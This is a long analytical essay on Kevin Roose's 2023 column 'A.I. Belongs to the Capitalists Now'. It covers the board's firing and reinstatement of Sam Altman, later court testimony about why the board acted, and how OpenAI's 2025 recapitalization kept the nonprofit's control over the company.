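# Kevin Roose's "A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now" and nonprofit control of AI companies

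## What the column argued and how it was received

"A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now" is a column by Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at The New York Times. It appeared on 22 November 2023, the day after the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to take back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had fired the previous Friday. Roose saw the episode as a victory for commercial interests and a defeat for people who had hoped a company's own rules and directors could keep artificial intelligence in check. Portside reprinted the column in full.

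### OpenAI's structure in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its founders, including Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Casey Newton, who co-hosts a podcast with Roose, explained in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* why they chose a nonprofit. They considered a government project but saw no feasible way to start one. They also considered an ordinary venture-backed start-up but did not want a single for-profit company to hold a technology that powerful. The founding announcement promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a line that later appeared in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to two state attorneys general from legal experts, nonprofit representatives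 and former OpenAI employees.

The founders had hoped for $1 billion in donations, but donors gave $130.5 million, according to the open letter. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Investors and employees could hold stakes and earn a return up to a limit, which for the first round of investors was 100 times their money. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

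The nonprofit's board controlled the new arm. OpenAI LP's primary legal duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the organization's principles. Every investor and employee agreed in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the business, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. *Not for Private Gain* quotes Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary "is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*. The directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. They had contracts with the business, but the board had no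 duty to protect their returns.

In November 2023 this board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

### From the firing to the agreed return

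On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman quit in solidarity. Over the weekend, talks on Altman's return failed, the board made Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research division. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit. Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI posted that it had reached "an agreement in principle" for Altman's return (Fortune, 2023). The new initial board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only previous member to keep a seat.

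### Four claims

Roose's argument breaks into four claims, and each could be right while the others are wrong.

Roose described the fight as one between two visions of AI. In the first, AI is a tool like the steam engine or electricity, and will bring prosperity and a great deal of money to the businesses that harness it. In the second, it is closer to an alien life form, a "leviathan" that people must restrain before it kills them. He wrote, "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost." He treated Sutskever, Toner and McCauley as representatives of the people who had thought hardest about AI a decade earlier, many of whom had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists work on catastrophic risks from AI.

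Roose's column conflates why the board fired Altman with who gained when he came back. Commercial interests could have gained from a fight that started over something else. Evidence that the directors fired Altman to slow the company down would confirm Roose's account of the cause, while evidence that they fired him over his honesty or conduct, and would have done so at any company, would count against it.

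The information available that week conflicted on whether safety concerns led the board to remove Altman. Platformer reported that Sutskever had told staff the removal was necessary to ensure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity. But the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with safety practices, and Shear wrote that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety". Roose's two teams were also less distinct than he described. Altman had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and D'Angelo served on both the board that dismissed Altman and the one that took him back.

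Roose then wrote that cautious people might still join the new board, but they "won't have veto power" or the old board's ability to shut the company down in an instant. He based this mostly on who the new directors were. Taylor had led the sale of Twitter to Musk, and Summers had called technological change "net good" for society. Roose also expected Microsoft to gain a larger voice, perhaps with a board seat.

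Formal control of a company is the legal right to appoint and remove its directors or chief executive, or to block its decisions, while effective control is the ability to enforce such a decision when staff, investors and partners resist it. The November agreement changed OpenAI's directors, but nothing the company announced that week took formal control away from the nonprofit. In their messages to staff, published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor promised to improve the governance structure and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer, which is less than the board seat Roose thought possible.

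I would put the weak point of Roose's comparison in what he credited to the old board.

The directors could have held out and let the staff leave. According to the employees' letter, they had told the company's leaders that destroying it might be "consistent with" the mission. But this was only a power to wreck the company, and the same work would probably have continued at Microsoft, which had offered to hire the people who left. The directors had no comparable power to keep OpenAI running under someone else. A fair test of Roose's claim therefore has to consider both the power to destroy the company and the power to run it. A new board would refute the claim if it removed a chief executive or stopped a profitable release on safety grounds, and the decision held. Legal changes that stripped the nonprofit of its rights would support the claim, as would a long record of the nonprofit not using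 them. The question stayed open after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, when Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control".

Roose then suggested that the result was "perhaps" inevitable, because people who wanted to slow down such an important technology were unlikely to govern it for long when so much money was at stake. This is the hardest of his claims to check, since nobody can rerun the five days with a better-prepared board. Comparisons with other companies help a little. Inevitability would look more plausible if safety-minded directors elsewhere also lost once the sums grew large, however well they handled the dispute, and less plausible if the outcome depended on avoidable mistakes, such as the board's failure to explain itself. Newton, writing on the Monday of the crisis, thought the board "was never going to win a fight with" Altman,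 even with good communication. Yet in the same article he imagined an Altman who gave up his side ventures, managed the directors' concerns and still built OpenAI into a giant, which implies that a clash was avoidable even if the board was bound to lose one.

Roose's broadest claim was about the rest of the industry. He called Anthropic and the open-source movement "the last vestiges" of a time when the people building AI tried to restrain it through organizational governance. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The open-source movement wants AI to stay free of corporate control. The two are an odd pair, since publishing a model for anyone to use does nothing to restrain it. Roose would be right if company structures meant to restrain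 AI died out, or survived without ever interfering with a sale. New companies adopting such structures would be evidence against his claim, and a case where one forced a costly decision for the sake of safety would be stronger evidence.

Roose's column was more hedged than its headline. The subheading describes the fight as "at least partly" about rival visions, and Roose writes only that the battle "appears to be over". He also pointed out that more conventional governance was good news for Microsoft and for the thousands of businesses that relied on OpenAI and did not want to switch suppliers quickly.

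The ending is harder to reconcile with the rest of the column. Roose concluded, "Now, the utopians are in the driver's seat," although the headline was "A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now." He may have meant people who expect AI to bring general prosperity, which was part of his first vision. But utopians and investors can want different things. An investor may drop a product that loses money or invites lawsuits, while someone who believes AGI will transform the world may continue at a loss. A WIRED article from the same week, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, made the opposite claim, that AI start-ups now felt less like utopian projects and more like conventional ventures seeking a return.

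### Reactions in November 2023

One possible objection to the column's claim that capitalism had won is that OpenAI's staff had just fought to keep working for a nonprofit, when they could have moved to Microsoft, one of the largest for-profit companies in the world.

Microsoft's offer was real. In the messages from Altman and Taylor, Altman told staff afterwards that Microsoft's leaders had been "ready to welcome all of us" if the effort to return failed. But "working for a nonprofit" is a loose description of the employees' jobs. OpenAI stated as early as 2019 that its for-profit arm employed most of its staff, and in November 2023 those employees were trying to overturn a decision by the nonprofit's board. They also had a financial motive, whatever they thought of capitalism, because a stake in OpenAI was worth more if the company survived.

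Axios' *How OpenAI is testing tech's shibboleths* directly linked employees' fierce loyalty to Altman with the substantial equity he had given them in the $86 billion organization he had built. Loyalty to a nonprofit and a financial motive would both explain why the staff wanted to stay at OpenAI, so their choice alone doesn't show which one motivated them. Roose's column describes two teams and leaves out the several hundred employees whose threat to leave did most to bring Altman back.

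Several writers assessed the same events that month. Their views bear on Roose's claims, though they were not replying to him.

The legal scholar Katharina Pistor came closest to Roose's argument about inevitability. In Project Syndicate's *In AI, Capital Wins Again*, Pistor called the saga neither novel nor surprising, because capital usually wins when people hold competing visions for a new product or business model, and wrote that the nonprofit had "failed spectacularly" to control its for-profit subsidiary. The financing supports this view, since OpenAI was losing money and needed more, and Microsoft could offer jobs to everyone who left. But Microsoft had no vote on the board, and much of the pressure that made the directors give in came from employees. Pistor's claim that capital usually wins also allows for exceptions, unlike Roose's claim of inevitability.

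The Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* agreed with Roose about the outcome and went further. It argued that very rich people who disliked a personnel decision had "defanged" the nonprofit, and that its board now answered to Altman, who answered to financial interests. The new board, which included an observer from Microsoft, gave this account some support. But the article concedes that no outsider knew why the board had fired Altman, and it focuses on investors, mentioning the threatened walkout by hundreds of employees only in passing.

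Mathew Ingram gave a more mixed assessment in CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). He agreed that those who wanted to speed AI up had "won the day", since Toner and Sutskever were off the board, but said Altman's return was "not an all-out victory". Altman and Brockman had lost their board seats, and the new directors had agreed to investigate the events behind the firing. Roose mentioned neither concession, and both matter to his claim about the veto because they left Altman answerable to a board on which he had no vote.

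Axios reported that much of the board that fired Altman held the "longtermist" view within effective altruism, on which avoiding an AI catastrophe matters far more than making money from AI products. WIRED reported that all three independent directors had connections to the movement. The board took an enormous risk with the company and explained almost nothing, but effective altruism may not be to blame. OpenAI's own documents required directors to put the mission ahead of money, whatever they thought of effective altruism, and Sutskever, who joined in the firing, was a founder of the company. If the quarrel was over Altman's candor, as the board stated, the directors' philosophy may explain little about it.

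Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, focused on the board's power rather than on who had won. In June 2023 Altman had told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." Ord replied in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* that "they couldn't fire him, and that was bad". He added that if the board really had been powerless, exposing this was probably good. Altman had offered the board to the public as a safeguard, and people who rely on a safeguard are better off knowing that it does not work. But one lost fight is weak evidence that the board was powerless in general, because a board that had prepared its case and told staff its reasons might have done better.

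Several people in the same article concluded that governments should step in. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, took the affair as proof that "we need to have regulation", and Nicolas Moës of the Future Society, a think tank, argued that only governments can say no to investors. Roose's column does not discuss regulation. Even if he was right that companies could no longer restrain themselves, others might still be able to.

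### Roose's later work

Roose kept covering the conflict. In June 2024 he reported in the Times that current and former OpenAI employees had accused the company of putting profits and growth first. Newton quoted the passage in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

Roose has since left the Times. His website lists him as a contributing writer at The Atlantic and as co-host, with Newton, of the podcast *Machine Gods*. His book *The AGI Chronicles*, which NetGalley's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) dates to 6 October 2026, draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The website's selection of his past articles leaves out the 2023 column, and neither the site nor the summary in NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) mentions the column's thesis. According to that summary, the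 book reminds readers that the billionaire executives behind AI have been fighting for a decade or more over whether it could escape human control. The column, by contrast, put the people who feared AI and the people who stood to profit from it on opposite teams.

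## The firing and return of Sam Altman: what later evidence shows

### Why the board fired Altman

The directors' only stated reason for dismissing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid", and they gave no examples. Two days later, they added that his behavior and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Most of what outsiders have learned since comes from a law firm's 2024 review and sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission.

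A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, and concluded that the November statement had given the board's reasons accurately. It also found that the board had not fired Altman over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

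This is the most direct evidence that the firing was not a fight over safety, but the public has seen only a summary, which OpenAI released on the day it put Altman back on the board. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the company had never released a written report. The findings also don't settle whether Altman lied. The summary doesn't describe his conduct, and a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct doesn't require it to.

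Sutskever supplied much of the missing detail in sworn testimony before the trial, on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it unfeasible while most of the directors were friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession, leaving a board of six on which four votes were enough. The independent directors, most likely through D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and he thought the directors should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

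Most of the examples the lawyers went through with Sutskever were about management. In one, Altman had told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another, Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. Sutskever testified that Altman should have rejected them outright, which seems inconsistent with a plot to put the most safety-minded people in charge.

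The memo was also seriously flawed because Sutskever did not check Mira Murati's accounts with the people they concerned. Murati, then the chief technology officer, had supplied most or all of its screenshots. Sutskever wrote, for instance, that Altman had lost his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to other people named in the memo, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

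Sutskever had left OpenAI to found another AI company, but he still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had risen in value, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His account of the memo is more believable because it hurt Altman and so went against his financial interest in OpenAI. His criticisms of the directors, made in answer to OpenAI's own lawyer, were more favorable to the company.

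In May 2026 the jury heard similar complaints from other witnesses. Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley also testified to lies and resistance to oversight, and said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati accused Altman of saying one thing to one person and the opposite to another. But she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), and she called her concerns "completely management related". Altman disputed the testimony and told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

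All of them had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had cost them their seats, Murati runs a competing start-up, and Musk wanted the court to remove Altman. A good part of the case against Altman also goes back to Murati. Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's concerns, and Sutskever's evidence came largely from Murati.

The directors had their own complaints. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, they were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he claimed not to benefit from it. Shivon Zilis, a former director who has four children with Musk, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board.

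None of these witnesses described a vote on whether to slow AI down. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has said that the story of a coup by safety advocates or effective altruists is false, and the testimony mostly supports him. Safety was still relevant, because some of the alleged deceptions were about safety reviews.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes two of them. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports a third allegation. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had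 exempted a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, which involved GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it.

These allegations are compatible with WilmerHale's finding, because a director can think a model harmless and still object to a false report about its review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming facts they still had to prove, but his point isn't specific to AI. An airline's directors would also object to a false maintenance report. Toner seems not to have thought highly of the reviews themselves. In Lopatto (2026)'s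 account of her deposition, she described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

McCauley linked Altman's conduct to the mission more directly. She testified that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board really oversaw the for-profit business, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. On this view, OpenAI could not tolerate dishonesty that another company might, because its board was supposed to be the safeguard and needed accurate information to do that job.

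The best evidence for Roose's version is Sutskever's testimony that, on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, another Anthropic founder, joined a call and expressed excitement, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner publicly disputed his account, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Even if Sutskever remembered correctly, the directors urgently needed someone to run the company by then. Their interest in Anthropic is some evidence of whom they trusted with AI, but weak evidence of why they fired Altman.

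Toner's seat had also been in dispute. In October 2023 she published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, discussed it with Altman and at one point supported removing her. A month later he and Toner both voted to remove Altman. The struggle for control of the board may have deepened the directors' distrust, but it can't explain why Sutskever, who had sided with Altman against Toner, wanted to remove him.

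Distrust of Altman is therefore the best-supported reason for the firing, and the directors' concern for safety probably made that distrust harder to tolerate. This counts against Roose's account of the cause. The people who wanted AI restrained did lose influence that week, but the directors did not fire Altman in order to restrain it.

### How Altman came back

On 16 November four directors signed the document that fired Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, and their signatures were legally sufficient. WilmerHale found that the directors had not told key stakeholders in advance and had not expected to destabilize the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

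The directors then said almost nothing, so employees had to guess at the reasons for the decision. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever and Murati were the two executives who could have explained the decision, but Murati kept quiet about her part in it. According to Toner, Murati had told the board that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati was pivotal to doing that. She said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind", and faulted her for not telling her team how much her own complaints had mattered.

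Murati, by contrast, testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Yet she texted Altman that weekend that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" he could not be chief executive. She may have found those reasons inadequate. The texts also indicate that she had already rehired Altman, and the board replaced her with Shear within two days of appointing her.

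Microsoft's offer then made a mass resignation less risky for employees. Employees who walk out normally lose their salaries and their colleagues, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire everyone at OpenAI to work under Altman. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, quotes an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. The directors could keep the company's name and legal rights but could not easily replace its researchers or servers.

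More than 750 employees signed the letter threatening to leave. They complained that the way the board had fired Altman "jeopardized all of this work", and that the board had replaced Murati against the company's interests. Murati was the first to sign. Microsoft made the threat credible, but she testified that staff, not Microsoft, had organized the letter, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*.

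Murati at first told Altman that sending the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit. According to Sutskever, Toner had told the executives that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. But early on Monday, Murati wrote to Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed. Even without Sutskever, the other three directors were a majority of the four-member board and could have refused to resign. They had formal control until they gave it up on Tuesday.

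The employees also had a lot of money to lose. A commentary in Fortune (2023) pointed out that before the firing, Altman was arranging a tender offer, in which outside investors would buy employees' shares. Because OpenAI is private, its staff had had few chances to cash out. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that after the firing, investors were pulling out of such deals and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The sale eventually closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring dilution, an employee whose stake was worth $1 million at the earlier price could now sell it for about $2.8 million.

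The Harvard Law Review chapter concludes that OpenAI had protected its mission against the wrong people. Its rules limited shareholders' power, but it had given large stakes in future profits to employees and to Microsoft, whose labor and computers it needed. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders". Their stakes and OpenAI's dependence on them explain why they had so much leverage. But the chapter's account of what happened inside OpenAI is, by its own description, speculative, and a financial motive does not prove that employees or Microsoft acted on it.

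Sutskever had more money at risk than almost anyone. He owned $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman, according to The Verge (2026). He voted for the firing anyway, which is hard to explain by greed, and testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. He said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. He may also have wanted to protect his fortune, and he has good reason not to mention that.

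Employees could also want OpenAI to survive without approving of what came next. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there until the end of 2024, told the jury she had worried about the new directors' lack of comparable safety experience. Even so, the letter would probably have drawn fewer signatures without the share sale, though nobody can say how many fewer.

### Whether a better-prepared board could have won

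Two weeks after Altman's return, Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, offered a theory of why such structures fail. His Harvard Business Review article drew on what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", the tendency of companies to shed their social commitments.

In their model, a company could earn more by doing something harmful, such as polluting. A bidder who plans to do this offers to buy its shares at a higher price. Many shareholders would prefer a clean company, but they sell because each owns too few shares to stop the takeover by refusing. Directors who want to keep control expect this and adopt the harmful strategy themselves.

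Nobody could buy OpenAI in this way, because its investors had no vote. But Tallarita argues, as the legal scholar Matteo Gatti explained in a review for Jotwell, that Microsoft could in effect buy OpenAI without paying its shareholders by hiring Altman and his key colleagues. This put the employees in much the same position as the shareholders in the model. One researcher who refused to sign would not have saved the nonprofit's authority, and might have ended up in an empty office with worthless equity.

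Tallarita also argued that a stricter structure would not solve the problem. A company whose contracts ruled out pursuing profits would attract less capital than competitors with vaguer terms, and would fall behind them. Stricter limits on investors in 2019 might have left OpenAI with too little money to become an important AI company.

The theory fits Altman's return better than his firing. If the directors acted because they thought he was dishonest, they were not resisting a particular profitable plan, and the same pressure would have protected any chief executive whom staff and investors badly wanted to keep. Fried and Reiter, in a paper summarized by Governance Intelligence, raise an opposing worry. They argue that critics have paid too much attention to commercial drift and too little to the danger that directors insulated from investors will sacrifice those investors' interests to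 the mission. OpenAI's investors faced that danger on the weekend when its directors seemed ready to let the company collapse.

Tallarita did not call failure inevitable. "Perhaps it is possible to design a waterproof solution," he wrote, though no corporate planner had yet found one (quoted in Board Agenda, 2023). He suggested outside scrutiny of directors' decisions and incentives for them to pursue the social goal. Neither would have helped much that weekend, because the directors were, if anything, too willing to put the mission above the company.

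Better preparation might have helped the directors. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to their inexperience in board matters. WilmerHale found that they had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo, which would have made their case less dependent on Murati. They could also have found a permanent successor before firing Altman, and asked Murati whether she would defend the decision in public before they put her in charge.

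Some of this would have been risky, because every extra interview would have made it more likely that Altman heard about the discussions. Sutskever kept them secret because he thought Altman would stop them. Murati wanted Altman to stay, so she might have refused to help however the directors approached her. The share sale and Microsoft's interest in OpenAI would have existed in any case.

But convincing some of the employees could have been enough. The threat to leave worked because almost the whole company made it. If a few hundred employees had seen good evidence and decided to stay, Shear would have had a damaged company to run instead of an empty one, and Altman would have had much less to bargain with. Roose's suggestion that the board's defeat was "perhaps" inevitable is therefore too strong, although this board was very likely to lose given how it acted. It had built its case in secret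 on material from two executives, both of whom had signed the letter against it by Monday.

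## OpenAI since 2023: what power the nonprofit kept

After Altman returned, OpenAI's nonprofit still had every legal right it had used to fire him. Taylor and D'Angelo stayed on the board as it added members, and on 15 September 2024 the board gave its Safety and Security Committee written authority over how the company develops and releases models. Three months later, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business.

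### The plan OpenAI abandoned

Under the December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have held shares reportedly worth about $30 billion, with no more power than any other minority shareholder. The plan would have confirmed Roose's prediction about the veto, because the nonprofit's directors would no longer have governed the company.

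Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October after news of the conversion came out. OpenAI is a Delaware charity, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations also petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but it still accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

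The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Jennings had an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI needed both offices not to object, and it's hard to see why else the company would have given up a plan its investors could easily understand. If that account is right, the nonprofit kept its power because state officials insisted on it.

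### What the attorneys general secured

The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. It turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The table condenses a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the 2025 open letter.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since 28 October 2025 |
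| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | A minority shareholder's votes | Choice of the company's directors, and approval of safety decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | Only on safety and security |
| AGI, once developed | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above investors' caps | Roughly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a warrant |

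The 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. The warrant entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

The Foundation's control does not depend on that stake. In most companies, ordinary shares carry the votes for directors, so an owner who sells the shares also gives up the votes. At OpenAI, special Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds, carry the sole right to appoint directors and the right to remove them. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26 percent and still control the board.

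The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the company to get the Foundation's written approval before it changes its stated mission, sells the business, or creates new shares that vote on directors (except some Class B shares).

These rights have two weaknesses. Other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. And the Foundation's board may decide to give up the Class N shares. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to reduce the shares' rights, which leaves time for a lawsuit. But the memorandum does not expressly require the state's consent.

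The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the company. It can demand changes to safety measures and halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

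This is the kind of veto Roose said cautious directors would no longer have. It plainly covers a decision to release a dangerous model, but its full reach is uncertain because neither the company's charter nor any public document defines "safety and security". Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could also conflict with the mission. Outside safety and security, the directors may weigh profit against the mission, as at any public benefit corporation.

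### Who holds these powers

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. Kolter chairs the safety committee. Desmond-Hellmann used to run the Gates Foundation, and Nakasone is a retired Army general. D'Angelo is the only remaining director of the four who voted to fire Altman.

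In July 2026, six weeks after OpenAI filed to list its shares, the OpenAI Foundation announced that two bank chiefs were joining both boards. David Vélez founded and runs Nubank, Latin America's largest digital bank, and Robin Vince runs BNY, an American financial services company. Both companies are OpenAI customers, and Taylor said the two men's experience would help OpenAI serve more businesses and people.

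The next appointment, in September, was very different. The OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who in Roose's terms belongs to Team Leviathan. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests. He sits on the Foundation's board and its safety committee, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. In its announcement, the Foundation praised a perspective that "takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks".

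The appointment also met a deadline. Both attorneys general had required the Foundation to appoint, within a year of the recapitalization, a second director who served only on its board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, called the appointment a last-minute move that looked like public relations after a summer of bad news. It came seven weeks before the deadline, and the new director has a full vote whatever the motive for the appointment. But of the Foundation's 11 directors, only Kolter and Christiano have no second duty to the company. The other nine also sit on the company's board.

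### The 2023 dismissal under the rules of late 2026

In 2023, a single six-member board controlled all of OpenAI, and four votes were enough to remove Altman as chief executive. The following count is of the votes needed to replace him now if directors lost trust in him again. It assumes that each board decides by simple majority with every member voting.

The direct route is through the company's board, whose nine members all sit on the Foundation's board too. Five votes would be enough, but Altman would presumably vote no, so all five would have to come from the other eight members. Kolter and Christiano would have no vote.

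The other route is through the Foundation, where six of 11 votes make a majority. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to remove Altman as chief executive, they would need the support of four of the nine directors who serve on both boards. Those four would be a minority on the company's board, but the Foundation could replace Altman on that board with someone who agreed with them. The company's board would then vote five to four to dismiss him. The two independent directors therefore give a small advantage, reducing the number of other directors needed from five to four.

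Investors could not easily reverse this. They could remove three of the nine company directors within a year by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation still held 26 percent and voted those shares against removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. Even if investors removed directors, the Foundation alone would choose the replacements.

The reason for the dismissal would also matter, because the rule that puts the mission first covers safety and security, and a chief executive's dishonesty might not qualify. If it didn't, directors could have to consider only the mission when they met as the Foundation's board but weigh shareholders' interests when they met as the company's, a conflict the 2023 board did not have.

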